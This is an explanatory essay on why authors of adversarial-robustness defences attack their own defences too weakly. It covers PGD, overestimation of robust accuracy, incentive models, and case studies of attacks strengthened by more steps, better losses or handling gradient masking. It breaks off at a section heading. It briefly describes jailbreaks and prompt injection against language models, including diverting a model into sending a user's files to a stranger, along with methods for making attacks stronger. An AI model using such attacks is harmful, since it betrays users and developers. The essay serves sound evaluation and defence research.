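# Conflict of interest in adversarial machine learning: why authors attack their own defences too weakly

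## Adversarial attacks and what a robustness figure means

Adversarial machine learning studies how someone can choose inputs that make a machine learning model fail, and how to build models that withstand such attacks. A defence paper has to include attacks, because for most models attacking a defence is the only practical way to find out whether it works. The people who run those attacks usually invented the defence, so they have an interest in its surviving. That interest can distort the published result because a robustness figure, unusually, depends on how hard the person measuring it tries to break the defence.

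### Adversarial examples and threat models

Much of the theory developed around image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input changed, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Without limits the task would be trivial, because an attacker could paste a dog over a picture of a cat, though a classifier that then answered "dog" would be correct. For images the usual limit is a cap, written ε, on how far any single pixel value may move. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public ranking of defended models, sets the cap at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may rise or fall by at most 8, which a person hardly notices. The RobustBench ranking was still the most widely used of its kind in 2026,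 according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

The cap is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives malware detection as a contrasting case, where the only error of interest may be a malicious program classified as benign. The attacker may change the program as much as they like, provided it still does its damage.

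An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate how the output responds to any change in the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see what comes back, which may be a full set of scores or just the final answer. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume in either case that the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from any password-like secret it uses. Security researchers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle.

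An attacker must also stay within the threat model to refute a robustness claim. An adversarial example at 16/255 is worth knowing about, but it does not refute a claim of robustness up to 8/255. A robustness claim with no stated threat model cannot be refuted.

### Projected gradient descent

Most image papers use an attack called projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its type. It relies on the loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the correct label y for the image x. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find out whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value for each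 pixel would make the model do worse.

1. Start from a random point x₀ inside the permitted range around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back: return any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then check whether the model returns a wrong label.

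Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the update in a form that, for a cap on each pixel, comes to

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient, sign keeps only its direction for each pixel, and Proj is the return to the permitted range. Take a pixel with original value 100, a cap of 8 and a step of 2, and suppose for simplicity that the attack starts at 100. If the gradient points upwards every time, the pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back to 108.

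Whoever runs the attack chooses the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the number of random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They acknowledged that their search might have missed isolated points with higher loss. Their evidence comes from networks with usable gradients, but some defences, deliberately or accidentally, make the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking).

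### Why a measured figure can only be too high

Take n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, a model f, and the set Δ of all changes that the threat model permits. True robustness, R*, counts the inputs for which no permitted change works:

R* = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ) / n

Hardly anyone can compute this for a model of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method solves it in general without the running time exploding as the problem grows. So researchers run some particular attack A, which proposes one permitted change A(xᵢ) for each input, and report the robust accuracy under that attack, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly:

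R(A) = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ + A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n

If no permitted change works on an input, then the change that A proposes does not work either. Every input that counts towards R* therefore counts towards R(A) as well, and R(A) ≥ R* whatever the attack. The difference, R(A) − R*, is the overestimation gap. A perfect attack brings it to zero, and nothing brings it below zero. (Papers often use "robust accuracy" for both quantities, which makes it easy to read a measurement of the first kind as a statement about R*.)

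A successful attack proves a weakness, because anyone can check the adversarial example it produced. If an attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack was weak, and readers can't tell which from the robustness figure alone.

Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered images correctly. Its authors run attack A, which breaks 30 of them, and report a robust accuracy of 70%. Somebody else then runs attack B, which breaks 55, including all 30 that A broke, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 45%. The 70% figure is still correct for attack A, but it overestimates R* by at least 25 points, since a third attack might break more images.

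A stronger attack may miss some images that a weaker one breaks. If B had missed 10 of the images that A broke, the two together would have broken 65, giving a bound of 35%, lower than either attack gives by itself. This is why Carlini and colleagues want results counted image by image, with an image counted as broken if any of the attacks breaks it.

Real models show both effects, sometimes in extreme form. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran four attacks on each of 49 published models. One CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 89.48% under one version of projected gradient descent and 0.00% under another. The two versions differed mainly in their loss function. A second model classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, and one of the four attacks did not lower that accuracy at all. The best single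 attack lowered it to 20.44%, and the four together lowered it to 18.50%. Anyone who had run only the attack that failed would have had an excellent result to publish, and it would have been honest in the narrow sense that the attack did fail.

Ordinary test accuracy does not systematically fall when the tester is more skilled or diligent. The tester draws a sample of images and counts the correct answers. A sample of 200 images gives a noisier figure than one of 10,000, but if the sample is fair, the figure is not biased in the model's favour. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the contrast formally. The loss on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, while the loss under one particular attack is biased towards making the model look safe. They call the shortfall the model's "obscurity"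 to that attack, which is the overestimation gap in units of loss.

Random sampling cannot replace a search for failures, either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker needs only to find one and then use it.

For a few small networks, the gap between the robust accuracy measured by an attack and the true value can be calculated. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) framed whether any permitted change to an input would fool the network as an optimisation problem that a solver can settle either way, and applied this method to handwritten-digit classifiers. On a network trained for a cap of 0.1 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), projected gradient descent gave a robust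 accuracy of 95.89% against a true value of 95.62%, a gap of about a quarter of a percentage point. On a network of the same design trained for a cap of 0.4, the figures were 60.78% and 51.02%, a gap of nearly ten percentage points.

These networks had no component meant to obstruct an attack, so a sizeable gap between the attack's result and the true value can arise without one. However, Tjeng and colleagues were presenting the solver, not the attack, and a more thorough attack might have narrowed the gap. The true values do not depend on how thorough the attack is, but the computation needed to find them grows quickly with network size, and these networks were tiny by current standards.

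Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which it can be proved that no permitted change fools the classifier. It gives a lower bound on R*, often a very cautious one. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's tests, certified robustness is 93.32% and accuracy under attack is 93.96%, so R* must lie between the two.

### Language models and attack success rates

Work on language models mostly concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in data the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and these divert the model from its user's task, for example by making it send the user's private files to a stranger. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as the same problem that the field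 had already studied for a decade with images.

Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack succeeds. For a classifier that gets every unaltered test input right, this equals 100% minus the robust accuracy. A low success rate, like a high robust accuracy, can result from a strong defence or a weak attack. For language models, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate depends on which harmful requests the testers chose, how they combined repeated tries, and the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success.

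The number of tries matters because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a jailbreak works one time in a hundred, independently on each try. A tester who tries it once per request will report a success rate of about 1%, while one who tries it a hundred times per request and counts any success as a break will report about 63%. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what an attacker who can keep trying for free would achieve.

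The judge can introduce an error in the opposite direction. With images, the correct label determines whether the attack worked. With language models, a judge that only searches the reply for certain phrases may count a harmless answer as a success, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The inequality R(A) ≥ R* therefore carries over to language models only if the counted successes are real, which somebody has to check.

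### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed set of attack inputs, or an unmodified attack method, that was not designed for the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and tuned against it. The distinction depends more on how a method is used than on the method itself. For example, projected gradient descent is static with its default settings but adaptive when its loss function is rewritten to get round a particular defence. For language models, the typical static test is a list of published jailbreak prompts that worked on an earlier model.

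Both kinds give a valid upper bound on R*, but the static bound tends to be loose for new defences. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers developed existing attacks, and chose their default settings, against existing defences, so these attacks may well do poorly against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. A real attacker chooses the attack after seeing the defence.

How much effort that attacker will make is separate from what they know. Attack effort covers the thought, tuning, computing time and number of tries that go into an attack. The word "adaptive" does not specify any of these, and an adaptive attack can take an afternoon's work or three months'. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to imagine an attacker who will take whatever time is needed. Nasr and colleagues likewise assume large computing resources, except against defences that, like good encryption,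 would take more computation to break than present technology can supply. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not qualify for this exception.

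## Why authors gain from attacking their own defence weakly

A team that tests its own defence decides when to stop attacking it. Stopping early usually makes the reported robustness higher and the paper easier to publish. In research ethics, this is a conflict of interest whether or not the team takes advantage of it.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where ties between researchers and drug companies made the problem pressing. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest (quoted in *Conflict of interest*, part of TRREE's online course on research ethics). In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on his work in the National Academies' *Principles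 for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defining a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of such influence.

For a defence paper, the primary interest is an accurate estimate of how robust the defence is. The secondary interests include a publication, credit for a new idea, and a student's degree or next job. These are all legitimate, and the committee objects to them only when they outweigh the primary interest. Money is another secondary interest. Policies concentrate on it because it is easier to measure and regulate than the others, and the committee does not claim that it corrupts more. A university team with nothing to sell can therefore have a conflict of interest, just as a company testing its own product can.

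A conflict of interest comes from a person's situation, so it exists even if the person resists it completely. The committee adds that a secondary interest can sway people without their noticing. Researchers often reply that they would never let it affect them, or that critics should judge the work and ignore their interests. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish a motive, because research involves many small decisions, and that the people who rely on a result often cannot check it. Both answers apply well to defence papers. A team may have many innocent reasons for running 100 attack steps instead of 1,000, and the surest way to show that its attack was too weak is to build a stronger one.

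Fraud, lack of skill and honest optimism can also inflate a robustness figure. Fraud involves a deliberate falsehood, such as inventing a result or hiding an attack that worked. An unskilled team tries hard but misses the attack that would have succeeded, while honest optimists stop looking because they believe the defence is sound. A conflict of interest can exist with or without any of these, because even an expert who intends to be fair stands to lose by finding the attack. Training helps the unskilled and punishment may deter fraud, but the conflict lasts as long as the people who benefit from the result also control the test.

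### Carlini's argument

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post of that February, applied this kind of reasoning to defence papers. Nicholas Carlini is a security researcher who has broken many published defences, and he had just spent two months breaking thirteen more with three colleagues. He argued that someone who has spent six months building a defence has no reason to try seriously to break it, because success would leave them with nothing to publish. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises, the first of which he takes for granted:

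1. The people who propose a defence choose, tune and run the attack that tests it.
2. More effort on the attack can lower the robust accuracy they report but cannot raise it.
3. A defence that its own authors have broken is hard to publish.
4. Effort on the attack takes time that they could spend on something else.
5. Reviewers seldom notice that an attack was weak.

If all five hold, a team does best for itself by attacking just hard enough to satisfy the reviewers.

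Carlini doesn't believe that anyone plans this. In his account, authors have limited time, good attacks take a lot of it, nobody insists on them, and the best they can lead to is a negative result. He also names two other causes, the difficulty of proper evaluation, especially for machine learning researchers with no security training, and a shortage of qualified reviewers. That shortage makes the fifth premise plausible, so it is partly a condition for the incentive to work and only partly a separate cause.

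### How well the premises hold

The first premise describes ordinary practice. Authors can choose much more than the attack. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure across the twelve language model defences they tested, so the test cases also differed from paper to paper.

When results are counted image by image, another attack can raise the number of broken images but never lower it, so the second premise holds, but only for a finished defence. While a team is still designing the defence, a successful attack shows what needs repair, and the repaired defence may score higher. The temptation to attack weakly should therefore be greatest near the end of a project, when the paper is nearly written and there is no time for a redesign. If the defence is robust, further attacks don't change its score, and the team loses only time.

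The evidence for the third premise is mostly Carlini's own experience. A team that breaks its own defence and shelves it leaves no public trace, so such cases are hard to count. Some indirect support comes from a neighbouring field that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which physicists use to describe things like the flow of air and water. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed this research in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. In a random sample of papers, they found 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones.

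Carlini adds that reviewers expected a defence to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and rejected good papers that made narrower claims. If he is right, a team that honestly reports its own attack cutting accuracy to a middling figure could have its paper rejected, even if the defence still partly works. But outsiders who find the same weakness can publish it as an attack.

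Carlini's team of four took two months to attack thirteen defences properly. Even if they worked on nothing else, that is less than three weeks of one person's time per defence, far below the six months he imagines for building one. They had years of practice, though, and a newcomer would need longer. Attacking language models also takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a short string of text to add to a prompt. It runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step, so it needs 256,000 queries to produce a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

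The fifth premise must sometimes hold, since leading conferences have accepted defences that outsiders later broke. Carlini partly attributes this to luck. Three major conferences had each recently received 50 to 100 defence papers, so a few were likely to reach reviewers with no experience of evaluating defences.

Together, the premises make a good case that the incentive exists, but they don't show how strongly authors respond to it or how much of the overestimation gap it explains.

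### Reputation, belief and inside knowledge

Fear of an embarrassing public break might keep authors honest, but there is little direct evidence on how much a break harms them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, cite research by Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones (2013) in which retractions led to a substantial fall in citations to the researchers' earlier work. A break is milder than a retraction, because the paper normally stays in the literature and on its authors' CVs. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that scholars often keep citing discredited work without knowing its status, and that a researcher can even gain citations by being corrected. The embarrassment may never come, and if it does, it comes late, perhaps after the student has graduated and found a job.

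Many authors probably believe in their defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that after working hard on a defence it is easy to assume that it is robust, especially when the first attacks fail. Authors who believe this may have no reason to shield the defence from a proper test, but they also have no reason to put effort into attacking it, because someone who is sure that no attack will work expects three more weeks of attacking to produce the same figure as before.

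Believing in a defence can also make people check their results unevenly. The team looks for a mistake in the test or a flaw it can repair when an attack unexpectedly succeeds, but may not check whether a bug caused an expected failure. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell defenders to change their mindset once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it is ineffective, which is difficult for people who have just spent months working on it.

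Authors have a head start in attacking their own defence because they already know how it works, but they aren't necessarily the best people to attack it. An outside attacker can learn the design from the paper and code, and authors are likely to know most about the attacks they had in mind while designing, which the defence already resists. Knowing how a defence works is also different from knowing how to attack it. To the extent that authors do have an advantage, it strengthens the incentive explanation, because when outsiders break a defence quickly, its authors can hardly have failed to break it because they didn't understand it.

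### How weak testing spreads without intent

The incentive can do damage even if no individual responds to it. Smaldino and McElreath argue that poor methods spread by a kind of natural selection. Research groups have different habits, and some habits lead to more publications. Groups that publish more train more of the students who go on to found their own groups, and those students take the habits with them. After a few generations, the habits that lead to more publications are widespread, including the careless ones, although everybody involved has been honest.

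To check the logic, they simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives (results that support a false hypothesis) but slower work. At each step a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). Positive results on new hypotheses always reach print and negative ones never do. The chance that a false hypothesis gives a positive result is

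α = W / (1 + (1 − W)·e)

where W is the chance that a true hypothesis gives one. In the runs where effort could change, W stayed at 0.8.

The laboratories start with an effort of e = 75, where α is 5%. The formulas imply that a laboratory at this level publishes on about 8% of steps and that 36% of its published findings are false. At the lowest effort, e = 1, α rises to 67%. The laboratory then publishes on 68% of steps, nearly nine times as often, and 88% of its published findings are false.

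At every step, one of the older laboratories closes, and a successful one founds a new laboratory that copies its habits with small random changes. Over a million steps, average effort collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, on terms meant to favour it: a laboratory lost 100 times the value of a new finding whenever somebody failed to reproduce one of its results. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories always avoided failed replications by luck, and these had the highest scores, so new laboratories copied their habits.

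Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report that a programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written description before the original pair joined the project. The rebuilt version exposed a coding error that affected only the runs in which laboratories could change how often they replicated. With the error corrected, replication took over almost completely for a while and then declined, but effort still fell.

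In adversarial machine learning, a comparable habit would be to test every defence with existing attacks at their default settings. More defences from a group with this habit would appear to survive, so the group would publish more, and its students would learn to test the same way. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation doesn't model attacks on defences, and they acknowledge that real careers depend on more than the number of papers. Still, it shows that weak methods can spread without bad intent.

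Smaldino and McElreath also give a reason to doubt that good advice is enough. A well-known 1962 paper urged psychologists to raise their statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of published work in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, with no sign of an increase over the period.

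### A small model of attack effort

A simple formula shows how the incentives combine. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. Let the author's payoff from attack effort e be

U(e) = p(R(e))·(V − q(e)·B) − c·e

Here R(e) is the robust accuracy the author measures with effort e, and p is the chance that reviewers accept the paper, which rises with R. V is the value of a published paper, and q is the chance that somebody later breaks the defence in public. B is the author's loss from such a break, and c is the loss from each unit of effort. Withdrawing the paper is worth 0, since the author can't recover the time spent building the defence either way.

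Suppose V = 10, B = 5 and c = 0.1, and the defence is weak. With an effort of 1, the author measures a high figure, so p = 0.5 and q = 0.3. With an effort of 10, the author finds the weakness and reports a low figure, so p = 0.05 and q = 0.05.

- Weak test: 0.5 × (10 − 0.3 × 5) − 0.1 × 1 = 4.15
- Thorough test: 0.05 × (10 − 0.05 × 5) − 0.1 × 10 ≈ −0.51

If the defence is sound, nobody ever breaks it and the figure stays high, so p = 0.5 and q = 0 at both levels of effort. The weak test then yields 4.9 and the thorough one 4.0. The author does better with the weak test whether or not the defence is sound, so sincere belief in the defence doesn't solve the problem.

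Each kind of remedy changes a different part of the formula. The table shows the effect of each when the defence is weak, again with invented numbers.

| Remedy | Change in the formula | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.15 | −0.51 |
| Automated attacks that cost nothing to run | c falls to 0 | 4.25 | 0.49 |
| Reviewers who reject most weak tests | p falls to 0.1 for a weak test | 0.75 | −0.51 |
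| Outsiders who break every weakly tested defence | q rises to 1 for a weak test | 2.40 | −0.51 |
| Much greater damage to reputation | B rises to 33 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| Acceptance that ignores the result | p is 0.5 for both tests | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| The same, with twice the damage to reputation | p is 0.5 for both tests, B rises to 10 | 3.40 | 3.75 |

Withdrawing the paper beats submitting it with the weak test only if B exceeds about 33, more than three times the value of a paper. Even then, withdrawing also beats the thorough test, so an author who fears embarrassment drops the paper instead of testing the defence properly. Free attack software changes little if the author can decide whether to use it. It matters more if reviewers insist on a particular attack, because the author then no longer chooses e freely. If somebody else runs the whole test, the author doesn't choose e at all.

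Reviewers have more influence over authors whose defences are sound. If the chance of acceptance with a weak test fell from 50% to below 41%, an author with a sound defence would do better by testing thoroughly. An author with a weak defence would keep submitting papers with weak tests until that chance fell to about 1%, because submitting takes almost no effort.

The last two rows correspond roughly to registered reports, which McGreivy and Hakim recommend for machine learning. Reviewers judge the plan before anyone runs the experiments, and the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The two payoffs are then so close that B has to rise only from 5 to a little over 7 for the thorough test to have the higher payoff. Random audits would change q. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*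 (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) added audits to Smaldino and McElreath's simulation to see whether they could prevent the decline in quality.

The formula simplifies a lot. In practice, effort varies continuously, authors can only guess at p and q, and some would test thoroughly even against their own interest because they want to know whether their defence works.

### The same pattern in drug trials and physics

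Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of such comparisons between newer schizophrenia drugs, 33 of which had company funding. Two physicians read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked and judged which drug each one favoured. In 27 (90%) it was the sponsor's, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid.

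Some of the possible reasons closely resemble a weak attack. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 mg. Others allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, although studies had found that doses above the best range of 4–8 mg caused more side effects and brought no extra benefit. A competitor's drug tested at the wrong dose, like an attack run with the wrong settings, performs worse than it could. Heres and colleagues describe most of the biases they found as subtle, and say they have no proof that these affected the results. Companies might also have published mainly the trials they won.

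McGreivy and Hakim's field is closer to adversarial machine learning, because careers and publications matter there more directly than sales. Researchers train a neural network to solve an equation and compare its speed with that of a conventional numerical method, the baseline. Of 82 papers that made such a comparison for equations related to fluids, 76 claimed that the network was faster, and 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and the conventional method was faster in seven. One network that was claimed to be 12 times faster turned out to be 35 to 500 times slower.

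They also examined how researchers treat unfavourable results. One family of neural-network solvers is well known to be slower than conventional methods. Of 60 papers using it, only 5 (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform conventional methods, although both groups could have reported it.

Neither parallel is exact. A weak baseline distorts a comparison but leaves the new solver's own running time correct, whereas a weak attack inflates the defence's robustness figure. The drug trials show how strongly results can correlate with sponsors' interests, and the physics papers show that a similar pattern can arise without a sponsor.

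McGreivy and Hakim also try to separate the causes. Some papers compared a network with an inefficient conventional method. They blame this largely on a lack of expertise, because choosing the best method for an equation can be hard even for specialists. Other papers compared a fast, approximate network with a slow, highly accurate conventional solver. Researchers can avoid this mistake just by running the conventional solver at lower accuracy, which makes it faster. McGreivy and Hakim blame this mistake mainly on researchers' freedom to make choices that favour a positive result, though they stress good intentions as well as bad incentives.

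### What the incentive and difficulty explanations predict

The main alternative to the incentive explanation is that attacking a new defence is difficult, so even a careful team can miss the attack that works. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues called this difficulty a large contributing factor, and a year later Carlini added incentives as another in a blog post.

Incentives and difficulty both predict that published robustness figures will be too high. An incompetent tester with nothing at stake would also overestimate robustness, because the measured value R(A) can never fall below the true value R*. So even a long list of broken defences doesn't favour one explanation over the other. The two explanations differ in where they predict a large gap between R(A) and R*.

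If authors respond to incentives, they should attack other people's defences harder than their own. Many papers compare a new defence with older ones, so this could show up within a single paper. A stronger attack would reduce the measured robustness of the new defence more than that of the older ones. If difficulty alone explains weak attacks, the drop should depend on how hard each defence is to attack, regardless of who built it. Under the evolutionary argument, groups with careless habits would be careless about everyone's defences and would publish more than careful groups.

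The kind of mistake also helps show whether authors attacked their defence weakly because of incentives or because strong attacks are hard to devise. If incentives are the cause, we would expect authors to skip easy, well-known checks that might spoil the result, but if difficulty is the cause, we would expect them to run those checks and miss attacks that require a new idea. The two causes are harder to tell apart for newcomers, who may skip a well-known check because they have never heard of it.

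Attacking a defence well should get easier as advice, experience and better software spread, but the incentive to attack one's own defence weakly should persist until the rewards change, though the weak attacks may become more presentable. Once reviewers ask for an adaptive attack, for example, papers will contain one, but it may not be strong. Only three of the thirteen papers in Carlini's account lacked an adaptive attack, which he counts as real progress, yet his team broke all thirteen defences. That result is equally consistent with token effort and honest failure.

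The difficulty of testing a defence and the incentive to test it weakly also reinforce each other. If anyone could test a defence properly in an afternoon, reviewers would catch most weak attacks and authors would gain little from them. Evidence for one cause is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other.

An experiment could separate weak incentives from lack of skill better than a list of broken defences can. It would pay a team for each additional image on which the team breaks its own defence, without providing new tools or training. If robust accuracy then fell sharply, the team must already have had the skill. If it stayed the same, either the team lacked the skill or the defence was sound, and only a stronger attacker could tell which.

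## How an attack ends up weaker than it could be

Running an attack involves many technical choices, and a bad one seldom produces an error message. The attack finishes but fools the model on few images, so the measured robustness is high. Fixing some mistakes requires a new idea, but others need only more computing time, which suggests that they stem more from incentives than from difficulty.

### Attacks that existed before the defence

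The easiest way to test a defence is to reuse inputs that fooled another model. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence that compresses each picture of a handwritten digit before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial examples against the network without the compression, then compressed them and found that most no longer worked. They claimed accuracy above 75% even if an attacker changed 55 pixels. This was hard to believe, since earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the network together. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

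The original test used a static attack set and attacked only part of the system. Attacking everything between the input and the final answer fixes both problems. Here that took only a little programming, because every step of the compression already had a usable gradient.

Default settings cause a similar problem. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early test of simple defences, ran an automated attack with the settings its inventors had used, but on different models. Varying the settings and keeping the best result for each input fixes this. It takes little thought but many runs, since trying every combination of three values for each of three settings takes 27 runs.

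### Too few steps and restarts

Ensemble Diversity is a defence that averages the outputs of several networks trained to differ from one another. The paper introducing it claimed a robust accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's attack was projected gradient descent with 10 steps, each a tenth of that limit. Ten such steps add up to exactly the limit, so a pixel that started at a random value on the wrong side of its original value could not reach the opposite edge of the allowed range, even if every step went the right way.

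Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Authors' settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Different type of attack added | 5% |
| Different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the first attack for more than 250 steps changed nothing, which suggested that it had converged. But a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original, found adversarial examples for every remaining image. A plateau therefore shows only that one method has stopped improving. Still, reducing accuracy from 48% to 7% required no new idea, only three runs of 250 steps instead of one run of 10. That takes 75 times as much computation, which is practical for small images.

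Restarts matter because each random starting point gives the attack another chance. Suppose that each restart breaks any given image with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The expected robust accuracy after r restarts is then

0.9ʳ

If each random restart of an attack has an independent 10% chance of succeeding on any given input, the measured robust accuracy is 90% after one restart, 35% after ten and about 0.5% after fifty. A team that stops after one restart would report 90% for a defence that has almost no robustness.

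In practice, some images are harder to break than others. Suppose instead that half the images are unbreakable and each restart breaks any of the others with probability 0.2. One restart again leaves 90% of the images unbroken, but fifty leave 50%. The result after one restart is therefore the same for a worthless defence as for one that protects half the images.

The way an attack is programmed can also make its steps too small. The usual update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so every step has full length. Another defence was tested with a custom version that leaves out the sign, which its authors told Tramèr and colleagues was deliberate. When a classifier is confident, the gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so without the sign the attack hardly moves. This attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard loss and more than 32% of the time with a loss whose gradient varies less.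 Such a large gap is unusual, and it led Tramèr and colleagues to look at the code. Using an established attack library avoids this mistake with almost no extra work.

### Loss functions that do not track success

The attacker tries to raise the loss, assuming that a higher loss brings the model closer to a wrong label. But the loss may be too hard to raise, or raising it may not have that effect.

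A classifier computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with exponentials. One of the thirteen defences typically gave the top label a score near 0 and all the others scores near −200. The other labels then have probabilities around e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient can be exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered the robust accuracy from 24% to 18%. The defence's network produces a list of numbers, and the label is whichever of several fixed points lies closest to that list. Tramèr and colleagues then used the distance to each wrong point in turn as the loss, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

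An attack can also be weak because raising its loss doesn't always bring it closer to changing the label. This happened with a defence that has one detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The paper that proposed the defence tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong detectors. If the correct detector gives 5 and the best wrong one gives 3, an attack that raises both by 4 increases the loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the label unchanged. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore maximise this loss and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They took each wrong class as the target in turn and raised its score relative to the highest other score, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

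This repair takes modest extra computation, about nine attacks per image instead of one when there are ten classes, but the problem is hard to notice. Tramèr and colleagues had themselves expected the defence to hold, and wrote that its authors seemed to have done everything right. Researchers can make a mistake like this without a conflict of interest.

### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking. A step such as rounding may have no useful gradient, random choices inside the defence may give a different gradient each time, or a very long chain of computations may shrink the gradient almost to nothing or make it explode.

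They also list checks that can reveal a weak attack. An attacker who can see the whole model should do at least as well as one who can only send inputs, and an attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. A larger cap on changes to the input should make the attack more successful, and without a cap it should always succeed. Each check requires little more than rerunning an attack the team already has, and software can now do some of them automatically.

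Researchers can misread the signs, however. One team, which built a defence on error-correcting codes, reported that accuracy fell as the cap rose, and took this as evidence against gradient masking. Yet accuracy was still nearly 40% at a cap of 0.5, which allows an attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The masking was apparently accidental. The code took exponentials and logarithms that largely cancelled out mathematically but made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20% at a cap of 0.031. Using five random starts for each wrong label brought it below 5%, compared with the 57% originally claimed.

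### Replacing a step on the backward pass

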